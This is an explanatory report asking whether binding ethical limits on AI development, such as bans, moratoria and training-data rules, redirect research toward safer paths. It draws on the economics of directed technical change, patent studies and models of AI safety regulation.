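# Can binding ethical limits on AI development redirect research toward safer technical paths?

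## What is a binding ethical limit, and what would count as redirecting research?

Binding ethical limits on AI development are rules that forbid developers to use an input or a method on moral grounds and penalise those who break them. Such a rule might bar developers from using private medical records, or outlaw a type of system. People who favour these limits often expect researchers who lose one route to look for another, which may be safer. Critics expect the limits to waste time or move the same work to another country. Proposals to ban some kinds of AI development outright have made the question current. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* includes an October 2025 statement whose signatories called for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across most mental work. In September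 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced a bill with the same aim from two members of the US Congress.

A limit is binding when it is backed by law, a treaty or the loss of funding, and it changes what at least some researchers would otherwise do. A law against a technique that nobody wants to use meets only the first condition, so it is not binding.

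### What a limit on AI could apply to

A modern general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network, made up of many layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, until the network does the task well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a model into stages, which draw on training data, computing power ("compute") and training methods.

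Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of what they do not want. In pre-training, the network then runs through billions or trillions of examples and picks up broad patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training turns the resulting "base model" into something useful. Developers may train it further on a chosen set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on answers that a computer can check. Finally, they build the model into a product, often with a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies.

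A legislator could set a limit at any of these points. Bengio and colleagues judge pre-training particularly sensitive to policies on compute or training data because it uses so much of both. But developers can partly replace one input with another, for example by using synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations generate, in place of some human-made material. They can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, which a cap on training compute alone would not prevent. Another option is distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such outputs. A developer barred from training on certain books could therefore train on the answers of another firm's model that was trained on them, unless the rule also covers outputs. This could be a safer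 path or a way around the rule, depending on the rule's purpose.

### Five kinds of limit, and why a pledge is not one

A condition on public funding binds only the people who take the money. The US limits on embryonic stem cell research worked this way, so laboratories with private money could continue the work. In AI, such a condition would apply to universities but not to most frontier development. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies pay most of that cost.

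A legal prohibition binds everyone within a territory, regardless of who funds the research. If a statute makes it a crime to destroy an embryo for research, a scientist can't avoid the ban by finding another domestic funder, but can still emigrate.

A moratorium binds for a period or until some condition is met. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), a draft bill from March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres, which house AI chips, until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium gives researchers the option of waiting. Those who expect it to end soon have little reason to spend years learning a different method.

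Rules on training data restrict an input to AI development but not the method. A developer may still build the same kind of model with the same techniques, but without personal records, for example, or works whose owners have opted out. How much this hinders the developer depends on whether other data can replace what is excluded.

Some binding limits ban a method or a type of system. On 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act began to prohibit AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The legal text, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever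 is higher. Those words cover selling and using, so any effect on research is indirect. Providers may still sell image generators that have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, as Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, so a company that wants European customers has a reason to work on those safeguards.

The categories overlap, and one law can combine several. The superintelligence bill, for instance, joins a permanent ban to a temporary pause.

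A company's voluntary pledge is not a binding limit, however sincere it is. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, yet Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary. A company can drop a pledge when it becomes expensive, which is just when a limit would start to redirect research. Competition makes this worse. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes remarks from early 2026 by the heads of two AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused as well, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same. A binding limit provides assurance that others will act too, but only for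 the firms and countries it covers.

Pledges are also poor evidence of what a limit would do. Companies choose their own promises, and probably prefer promises that cost them little.

### Where the effort goes

An invented example shows how many things can happen at once. Suppose that a field spends 100 research-years annually on one line of work, a research-year being one researcher's work for one year. A new limit makes this the restricted path, the line of research that the rule forbids or makes costlier, and the 100 research-years divide:

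- 30 go to a permitted path, a different line of research that the limit leaves open and that might do the same job. This is redirection.
- 25 go abroad with the restricted work, the plainest form of relocation.
- 20 stay in the same building and continue with other money, which is relocation to a new funder.
- 15 vanish because the researchers leave the subject (abandonment).
- 10 go on compliance, meaning duplicate equipment, separate accounts and legal advice, and yield no results.

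Delay is how much later useful results arrive because of the limit, so measuring it requires dates as well as a count of researchers. Suppose a result that everyone wants takes 300 research-years on the restricted path and would arrive in three years without the limit. If the limit leaves only 45 research-years annually on that path, at home and abroad, the result takes six years and eight months. The permitted path, with 30 research-years annually, might be quicker. If it needs 150 research-years in total, the result arrives in five years, a delay of two years. If it needs 600, it takes twenty years, so the restricted path produces the result first and the redirected researchers contribute little to it.

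The share of work that changed direction is 30%, but people on opposite sides could each make a case from these figures. A government that counted only domestic work on the restricted path would see it fall by 80%, from 100 research-years to 20, and might announce that the limit had redirected the field. A critic could correctly reply that 45% of the work continued much as before under other management, but that would leave out the work that did change direction.

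Some drafters of limits try to prevent companies from avoiding them by moving abroad. The data centre bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data …*. That would make it harder for companies to build there instead.

### Two meanings of "safer"

Even a limit that redirects a lot of research may not make anyone safer, because people use "safer" to mean two different things. They may mean that a technology was made in an ethically acceptable way, such as with data from people who consented or cells that required no embryo, or that it is less likely to cause harm in use.

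A limit on inputs can ensure that they were acceptably obtained without preventing harm in use. A language model trained entirely on consented text can still help someone write malicious software, since plenty of programmers would consent to the use of their code. Stem cells made from an adult's skin can still form a tumour in a patient. Conversely, developers can strip dangerous material out of data that they had no permission to use. Bengio and colleagues list two aims of data curation, which are reducing copyright and privacy violations and removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Filtering for the first aim protects writers, artists and the subjects of personal records, while filtering for the second protects potential victims of weapons or cyberattacks.

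A consent requirement can apply to how an AI system is used or to the data it is trained on. The EU's new ban depends on whether the person shown in the generated picture consented, so it addresses harm from use and doesn't restrict where the training images come from.

### The counterfactual problem

A safer substitute that appears some years after a limit might have arrived without it, because the science was ready or because the substitute was cheaper. Reprogrammed stem cells, which need no embryo, came about five years after the US funding limits, and whether the limits helped to bring them about is still disputed. It would also be easy to give a limit on AI too much credit. Developers already use synthetic data because it makes post-training less laborious. If a government restricted training data, the use of synthetic data would probably rise, and some of that rise would have happened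 without the rule.

The effect of a limit is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same field and years without the limit. The counterfactual can't be observed, so researchers have to estimate it. The usual method for a policy is difference-in-differences, which *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces back to the 1840s and describes as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Researchers measure a group that the policy affected and a group that it did not, both before and after the policy, then subtract the unaffected group's change from the affected group's. In a famous example, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts, David Card and Alan Krueger studied fast-food employment after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in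 April 1992. They used neighbouring Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

The same arithmetic works for a limit on research. Here are invented counts of papers published each year on a permitted path:

| | Before the limit | After the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the limit | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Country without it | 100 | 125 | +25 |

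The limit's estimated effect is 5 extra papers. The first country's count rose by 30, to 70, but the subject was also growing in the other country, where the count rose by 25. If the first country's count had risen by 25 without the limit, it would have reached 65, 5 fewer than the actual total. A simple before-and-after comparison would give an effect of 30 because it leaves out this growth.

That answer assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the limit, the average change would have been the same in both groups. Nobody can check this assumption directly. The answer also depends on the scale used to measure change. The second country's paper count grew by 25%. If the first country's would have grown at the same rate without the limit, it would have reached 50 papers, and the effect is 20, four times as large. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) describes this as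 a general weakness of the method, because trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the policy. This helps, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that trends can match before a policy and diverge afterwards for unrelated reasons. This is a particular concern with ethical limits because governments do not impose them at random. In a country that restricts a method, scientists may already have been losing interest in it, or voters may have soon pushed them to abandon it even without the restriction.

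Using difference-in-differences to study limits on research depends on two further conditions. First, the policy must have no effect before it starts. This condition may fail because researchers who expect a ban may switch early, and companies that expect a rule on chips may stock up. Second, the policy must not affect the comparison group. Baker and colleagues illustrate this condition with neighbouring counties, and relocation breaks it. Suppose that two countries each publish 100 papers a year on the restricted path. One bans the work, and researchers responsible for 30 of its papers move to the other. The counts become 70 and 130, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of minus 60, although the two countries still publish 200 papers in total.

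If every country joins a treaty, researchers have no non-member country to compare with the members. They have to make another comparison, such as between chemicals the treaty covers and similar ones it doesn't, and the reliability of their estimate depends on how similar the two groups are.

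## When does economic theory predict that a limit will redirect research?

Economic theory predicts that a limit will redirect research when the permitted path can substitute for the restricted one and the limit lasts long enough for the permitted path to catch up. This prediction comes from the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size, existing knowledge and policy determine which technologies researchers improve. Economists have applied it mostly to climate policy, so the best-known model and most of its tests concern energy.

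### From wages to pollution

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that when something firms need becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Higher wages, for instance, encourage the invention of labour-saving machines. This idea is called the "induced innovation" hypothesis. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) traces modern research on environmental policy back to it.

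Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, added market size to the theory in papers published in 1998 and 2002. Inventors can sell an improvement to everyone who uses a technology, so widely used technologies offer them more customers. This can work against the effect of prices, because scarce things tend to be expensive but have fewer users. Acemoglu's 1998 paper argued that new technologies had come to favour educated workers because growth in their numbers had enlarged the market for tools that suited them.

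### How scientists choose a path

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applies both effects to pollution. In its model, an economy makes one final product from a "clean" input, such as renewable energy, and a "dirty" input, such as fossil energy. Only making the dirty input damages the environment, which can recover from some damage but not from a disaster. If the model is applied to a limit on research, the clean input corresponds to the permitted path and the dirty input to the restricted path.

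Workers make both inputs with machines, and scientists improve the machines. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses to work on clean or dirty machines, whichever offers the higher expected profit. She then gets a machine of that type at random and has a fixed chance of improving it. If she succeeds, its quality rises by a set percentage and she earns the profits from it under a one-period patent. The next scientist to work on that machine starts from the improved version.

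This last step contributes to path dependence, the tendency of research to stay on the path that is already more advanced. A 5% improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one, so past successes on a path make further work there more rewarding.

The model has a fixed number of scientists and a single economy, so nobody can leave the field or move their work abroad. It can therefore show when the researchers who stay will change direction, but not how many will stay.

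Scientists compare the expected profit from research on the permitted path, Πc, with the expected profit on the restricted path, Πd:

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The letters c and d stand for "clean" and "dirty". If the ratio is above 1, research on the permitted path pays better. The first term compares the chances of success, η. The others are:

- the price term, based on the price p of each input. A higher price makes better machines for producing that input more valuable.
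- the market-size term, based on the number of workers L who produce each input and so use its machines.
- the existing-productivity term, based on the average quality A of the machines at the end of the previous period.

The number α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much production depends on machines. Acemoglu and colleagues set it to one third in their calculations.

Suppose the permitted path has half the quality of the restricted one and an equal chance of success. The existing-productivity term is then 0.5. But lower-quality machines make its input more expensive to produce, which brings the price term to 2, so the two terms cancel out. Only market size is left, and it depends on how easily users can replace one input with the other.

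The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily buyers can replace one input with another. If one input's price rises by 1% relative to the other's, buyers use about ε% less of it relative to the other. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Complements are things people need together, like printers and ink.

Without any policy, the profit ratio is roughly (ηc/ηd) × (Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)). This leaves out the small improvements that scientists make during the current period. In the half-quality example, it gives:

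| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Type of inputs | Profit from permitted research, as a multiple of profit from restricted research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.26 |
| 1.2 | Weak substitutes | 0.91 |
| 3 | Strong substitutes | 0.40 |
| 10 | Very strong substitutes | 0.016 |

When the two paths produce complements, scientists prefer to work on the less advanced one, because the weaker input limits production. When the paths produce substitutes, scientists prefer the more advanced one, and this preference gets stronger as substitution gets easier, since buyers then have little reason to choose the worse input. A promising substitute can therefore attract no research at all. If the permitted path starts far enough behind, every scientist works on the restricted path indefinitely and the gap between the two keeps growing.

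### Where a tax, a subsidy and a ban enter

A tax at rate τ on the restricted input shrinks the market for it and multiplies the profit ratio by (1 + τ)^ε. A subsidy at rate q on the profits from permitted research multiplies the ratio by (1 + q). In the half-quality example with ε = 3, the ratio starts at 0.40 and must rise about 2.5-fold to reach 1. A tax of about 36% or a subsidy of about 150% would achieve this, as would a 10% tax combined with a subsidy of about 90%.

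A ban on using the restricted input is equivalent to an infinite tax. Use falls to zero, so nobody can profit from improving the machines. A ban on research alone still lets firms use the machines they already have. Acemoglu and colleagues do not model such a ban, but a large enough subsidy would have the same effect on where scientists work.

With the same illustrative numbers, the model's equations imply that a sudden ban on use would reduce output by about 60%, because the economy would have to rely entirely on the inferior input. A ban on research would not reduce output at first, but growth would be slower for a while.

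### When a temporary limit is enough

When the two research paths are substitutes, even a temporary policy can redirect research permanently. While the policy lasts, only the permitted path improves. Once that path is slightly ahead, path dependence favours it, and scientists keep working on it without further intervention.

Redirecting research does not always stop the harm, which comes from using the restricted input. As the permitted path improves, workers move to it from the restricted one. But the restricted input also becomes relatively scarce, which raises its relative price and encourages firms to produce more of it.

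ε determines which effect is stronger. The inputs are strong substitutes if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 when α is one third. In that case, use of the restricted input does not grow in the long run, and a temporary policy prevents disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition.

If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the inputs are weak substitutes. Scientists still move permanently to the permitted path, but use of the restricted input keeps growing even though nobody is improving it. For example, if ε is 1.2 and the permitted path improves by 5% a period, use of the restricted input eventually grows by about 1% a period. To prevent disaster, the government has to restrict that input permanently.

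When the two inputs are complements, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on research, because scientists go back to dividing their work between the two paths once the subsidy ends. The economy can't keep growing without using more of both inputs, so the only way to avoid disaster is to stop long-run growth. A complete ban on the restricted input would stop production altogether.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider research that makes existing machines less polluting instead of replacing them. Subsidies for this work can prevent disaster too, but they have to be permanent, because the cleaner machines are a version of the harmful technology and never displace it. The subsidies also slow growth by taking scientists away from improving productivity.

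Research sometimes changes direction without any policy. If the restricted path uses a resource that is running out, the rising cost of that resource can push scientists towards a substitute.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose, for illustration, that the permitted path has a quality of 1 and the restricted path a quality of 2, and that whichever path scientists favour improves by 5% a period. If a limit moves all the scientists to the permitted path today, that path catches up after about 14 periods, because 1.05^14 is about 2.

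If the government waits 10 periods, the restricted path improves to 2 × 1.05^10, or about 3.26, before the limit takes effect. The permitted path then takes about 24 periods to catch up, so it does so about 34 periods from today, 20 periods later than if the government had acted immediately.

Acemoglu and colleagues also measure how much the transition slows growth, by counting the periods the economy needs after the switch to grow as much as it would have in one period without it. The last two rows of this table apply their formula to the example, with α set to one third.

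| | Act now | Wait 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the restricted path when the limit starts | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| Periods needed to catch up | about 14 | about 24 |
| Periods from today until the paths are level | about 14 | about 34 |
| Periods needed for one normal period's growth, if ε is 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Periods needed for one normal period's growth, if ε is 10 | 11 | 21 |

The transition is slower when the inputs are closer substitutes, because the economy then relies mostly on the better input. Improvements to the worse one therefore add little to output until it has nearly caught up.

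The example is highly simplified: every scientist switches at once and is just as productive on the new path, both paths improve at the same steady rate, and discoveries on one path don't help the other. Catching up would take longer if scientists needed years to retrain, and less time if they could bring useful knowledge with them.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' climate example, waiting ten years to act is as bad as losing 8.5% of consumption if ε is 10 and the government discounts the future by 0.1% a year, but only 0.04% if ε is 3 and the discount rate is 1.5%. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for someone who cares about the distant future and expects a close substitute.

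### Why a restriction works better with a subsidy

The best policy in the model combines a tax on the restricted input with a subsidy for permitted research, because each corrects a different problem. The tax makes firms pay for damage from the restricted input that they would otherwise ignore. Scientists also overlook the value of their discoveries to those who later build on them, so the subsidy gives them a reason to do early research on a path that is not yet profitable.

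A tax alone would have to be higher because it would have to do both jobs, and it would reduce production most when the permitted path was still poor. With ε at 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the initial tax would be 40 times as high as in the combined policy. Across their four cases, relying on the tax alone is as bad as losing 1.02% to 3.15% of consumption.

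This reasoning treats harm as something to weigh against output, which supporters of an ethical limit may not accept. Someone who thinks a method is wrong whatever its benefits would ban it even if that meant losing a lot of output. They would still have a reason to want the subsidy, because it speeds up development of the substitute and so makes the ban easier to keep in place.

### Do real researchers respond this way?

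Studies of patents support the theory's main predictions, although they mostly test the effects of price changes. In an early study, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), Popp used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how energy prices affect energy-saving invention. Invention also depends on existing knowledge, so Popp used citations between patents to estimate how useful that knowledge was to inventors. Higher energy prices and more useful knowledge both increased energy-saving invention.

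But the effect of prices was small. Citing Popp's estimates, Calel and Dechezleprêtre report that a price rise of nearly 10%, at the height of the late-1970s energy crisis, eventually increased the share of energy-saving patents by only 3.14%. National totals also make it hard to rule out other causes, such as an economic shock that affected both energy prices and patenting.

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) reduced this problem by comparing individual firms. They used records from 80 patent offices to study 3,412 companies and inventors with car patents between 1986 and 2005. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for combustion engines as dirty. They counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, to leave out minor ones.

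Fuel prices changed differently across countries, largely because of taxes, and firms differed in how much they depended on each country's drivers. The researchers therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, based mainly on where it had sought patents before 1986. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Electricity prices had the opposite effects, as the theory predicts, since most clean cars run on electricity.

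Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. When the researchers looked at fuel taxes alone, a 10% higher tax was associated with about 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. Using one alternative statistical method, they found no clear effect on clean patents, though they doubted that the method's assumptions suited their data.

They also found that firms' research was path dependent. A firm with a 10% larger stock of past clean patents went on to file about 3% more clean patents, while a firm with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents went on to file nearly 6% more dirty ones. Firms were also more likely to work on clean technology if their inventors lived in countries where other firms did so.

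Aghion and colleagues simulated the industry's future from 2005. The stock of clean knowledge overtook the stock of dirty knowledge in 2020 if fuel prices rose permanently by 40%, but only well after 2030 if prices stayed the same. The price rise was much less effective when they removed path dependence from the simulation. This fits the theory, in which path dependence makes research hard to redirect at first but then helps keep it on the new path.

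Two of the study's other results are less encouraging for advocates of limits. Stricter exhaust standards, which resemble a binding limit more closely than fuel prices do, had no detectable effect on clean or dirty patents, possibly because carmakers could meet the standards by improving combustion engines. Public research subsidies did not detectably increase clean patents either. Most of the subsidy money went to efficiency, and the subsidies did increase patents for more efficient combustion engines. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the recommended tax than for the recommended subsidy.

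The EU carbon market, which began in 2005, is another test. It caps the total emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants, whose operators must hold tradable permits for what they emit. The rules apply only to plants above a certain size, so a firm can be regulated while a similar firm with a slightly smaller plant is not. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched regulated firms with unregulated ones in the same country and industry, then used difference-in-differences to compare how patenting changed in the two groups.

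The carbon market increased low-carbon patents by an estimated 36.2% among the 3,428 matched regulated firms. Across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms in the data, the increase was 9.1%. But those firms file only a small share of Europe's patents, so the total number of low-carbon patents rose by less than 1%. Although low-carbon patenting was growing rapidly at the time, the market explained only about 2% of that growth.

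Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that the extra low-carbon work displaced research on other technologies. They also looked at 12,000 likely suppliers and customers of low-carbon technology and found no convincing evidence that the market had changed how much these firms patented.

The low price of permits may partly explain the small total. Permits averaged about €10 between 2005 and 2009, and their price was sometimes close to zero. Power companies could also reduce emissions without any research by running gas plants before coal plants, and this switch probably explains most of the early reductions. When an adequate substitute already exists, a limit can change what people use without changing what researchers study.

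These studies do not show what happens when a government bans a technology completely. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is a closer test.

### What would have to be true of AI

The theory applies to AI only if a limit leaves a permitted path open. A rule against training on certain books does so, because developers can still use licensed works, out-of-copyright works, or synthetic data. A ban on superintelligence forbids the goal itself, so no route to it would be legal. Researchers could still turn to specialised systems, for example to find new medicines. That would count as redirection if the goal is to cure diseases, but not if the goal is superintelligence itself.

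The permitted path must also be able to do the same job, and whether it can probably varies by task. Synthetic examples may replace many human-written ones in programming, where a computer can check whether a generated answer works, but they can't replace reporting on last week's events. A substitute is closer to a complement if it depends on what the limit restricts, as synthetic data does when it comes from a model trained on the forbidden books.

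Safeguards for existing AI models, such as filters that block dangerous answers, reduce the harm from those models without replacing them, much like research that makes a dirty machine less polluting. The economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that support for this kind of work would have to be permanent.

Finally, researchers must be able to switch and have a reason to. An engineer who loses access to one dataset can train the same kind of network on another with the same software and chips. A ban on large neural networks would be much harder to adapt to, because it would make many of the engineer's skills and tools less useful. The model also assumes that scientists follow profit, which fairly describes companies that sell AI, but university researchers depend more on grants and would need funding for the permitted path. The model's main version assumes a known harm and a single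 government, and either assumption could be wrong for AI.

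## When can a limit fail or backfire in theory?

Other economists have dropped the basic model's assumptions that the harm is known and that there is only one government. Computer scientists have modelled safety rules that apply to only some of the companies in a supply chain. In several of these models a limit fails to make people safer, and in some it makes them less safe.

### When nobody knows which path is harmful

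After the Second World War, engineers could build nuclear power stations with heavy-water or light-water reactors. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer and at first cost less to run, but submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies adopted the same design. When safety concerns halted new building after the Three Mile Island accident in the 1970s, other designs had already fallen behind. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) uses this example to explain why people want governments to steer research early, and examines whether a government should do so before it knows the harms.

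Gans imagines two new technologies, A and B. Some industries are better suited to A and others to B, and an industry that uses neither produces nothing. Over two periods, scientists choose which technology to work on, and each success improves it by one step. Both technologies have the same chance of being harmful. People can find out whether one is harmful only by using it, and the more industries use it safely, the lower the estimated chance of harm. If that chance starts at 40%, it falls to 25% when half of all industries use the technology safely and to zero when all of them do.

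The harm is larger than the benefit of one step but smaller than the benefit of two. For example, if each step adds a benefit of 10 and a harmful technology does damage of 12, the technology causes a net loss of 2 after one step and a net gain of 8 after two.

Now suppose that A has advanced one step and proved harmful, while B has made no progress. The best plan may still put most scientists on A, depending on how likely B is to be harmful. A success on A would bring a net gain of 8, while a success on B would bring 10 minus the expected harm. If B has a 30% chance of being harmful, its expected gain is only 6.4, and the best plan puts most scientists on A, a response Gans calls "doubling down". If B's chance of harm is 10%, the expected gain is 8.8 and B should get most of them. The tipping point in this example is a chance of one in six.

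Developing A further doesn't make it safer. The damage is still 12, but the technology's benefits now outweigh it. This result requires the damage to stay the same as the technology improves, which is doubtful for AI, since a more capable system can do more damage if misused. Gans notes that if damage grows in proportion to quality, progress can't turn a net loss into a net gain.

Gans then compares four policies for the second period, once A has proved harmful. Each does at least as well as the one before it:

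1. A ban on research into A does worst, because companies keep using the existing version, which does more harm than good.
2. A ban on using A prevents that. But it sends everyone to B, which may be harmful too, and it gives up the chance of a much better A.
3. A tax equal to A's harm keeps that chance open. B goes untaxed because nobody has shown that it is harmful, so companies use it too much.
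4. Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens. Users of B then have to allow for the possibility that they will be the ones who pay.

The move to B under a ban could be a regrettable substitution, meaning that the replacement proves harmful in the same way or another. A ban on use might also fail to redirect research. If scientists expect the government to lift the ban once A has improved, they have a reason to keep improving it. Gans sets this problem aside by assuming that governments keep their word.

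Liability has its own weakness because companies can't pay more than they have. In Gans's model, they pay at most the value the technology creates, so a technology worth 10 that does damage of 12 leaves 2 unpaid. The gap can be much larger. If a technology is worth 20 and has a 10% chance of causing damage of 1,000, the expected damage is 100, five times the benefit. But a company that can lose at most 20 expects to pay only 2, so it goes ahead. Gans accepts that the case for a ban is stronger when the harm exceeds any benefit the technology could bring.

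Liability can also discourage useful work. In a separate paper on how fast to adopt AI, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### The case for waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each industry chooses between a safe old technology and a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries using the new technology can't switch back to the old one. One of their examples is that AI may be impossible to remove from secondary schools even if it turns out to harm learning.

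People become more confident as time passes without a disaster, even if few industries use the technology. The best policy is therefore to let the least dangerous industries adopt it first. In one illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%. If a disaster happened, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output.

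With these numbers, if the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster, partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it.

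Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a binding limit, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Industries where the technology could do only limited damage may use it freely, while the government bars the others until a set date. They prove that if companies ignore part of the damage they cause, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation. A single tax on all users can't change the order in which industries adopt the technology, so a social media company that profits from AI-generated disinformation might still be among the first to adopt it, even if the disinformation is disastrous for democracy.

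The two papers disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions:

| | Gans | Acemoglu and Lensman |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn about harm | By using the technology | By waiting |
| The alternative | Another new technology with unknown harms | An old technology that is safe |
| Damage as the technology improves | Stays the same | Grows in proportion |
| Switching back | Always possible | Sometimes impossible |
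| Research | Responds to policy | Continues at a fixed rate |

The first four rows show why Gans sees waiting as a loss and Acemoglu and Lensman see it as a benefit. For AI, the third and fourth rows favour Acemoglu and Lensman when the worry is a catastrophe. Gans's assumptions are more plausible for ordinary errors that people can spot and correct. Acemoglu and Lensman also doubt that a government could credibly promise to tax the damage after a disaster. The tax would no longer change anyone's behaviour, because the companies still using the technology would be those that couldn't stop.

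Neither paper makes a general case for banning research. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate whatever the government does, so their argument supports delaying its use but does not show whether limits can redirect research.

When a technology's harms are uncertain, the best response is to test it before many people depend on it. Gans finds that if research can reveal harms, there is more reason to delay adoption and do the research first. A limit on use that still allows testing would permit this, but a ban on all work with the technology would prevent people from finding out whether the ban was needed. Testing is less useful for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system.

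### When the limit falls on the wrong company

One company may create a general-purpose model that another company adapts into a hospital's chatbot. A government may prefer to regulate the second company because it is closer to the patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make the chatbot less safe.

In their simplest model, a creator and a specialist first agree how to share the revenue. The creator then builds a model with some level of safety, and the specialist can add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the companies share revenue equally and the other numbers in the model are set to 1, their profits are:

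creator's profit = ½s − c²

specialist's profit = ½s − (s − c)²

Here c is the safety the creator builds in and s is the safety of the finished product. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. The table shows the equations' results for several minimum standards.

| Minimum standard | Safety from the creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
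|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30, specialist only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the creator, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, a creator that spends less on safety ends up with a less safe product and less revenue, because the specialist adds only 0.25 whatever the creator does. Under a legal safety standard of 0.40, the creator can spend nothing because it knows the specialist will have to bring the product up to that level. Safety ends up a fifth lower than without the rule, and the specialist loses most of its profit.

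In this example, a standard that applies only to the specialist backfires if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower standard has no effect, and a higher one improves safety but leaves the specialist worse off. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak standard backfires. In their simulations where the companies invest in both performance and safety, standards just below the unregulated level also backfired.

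A standard that applies to both companies can double safety and raise both companies' profits, as the last row shows. Each company would gain if the other spent more on safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Making the standard law makes both promises reliable. This may help explain why some AI companies have asked for regulation.

A newer model, from Tsoy's (2026) *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, casts doubt on the backfiring result. In it, one AI provider serves several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, and both the firms and the provider can reduce the risk by paying for more safety training. In this model, a minimum standard for the firms never reduces safety. A weak standard has no effect, and a stronger one increases investment in safety.

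Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost formula and its lack of direct competition and bargaining, but the equations suggest a more specific reason. In Tsoy's model, the firms have a target level of safety and make up any shortfall in what the provider supplies, even without a rule. A weak standard therefore doesn't give the provider a new opportunity to leave the work to them. The provider also negotiates its fee after investing in safety, so if a strict standard makes safety training more valuable to the firms, the provider can charge more for having done some of it.

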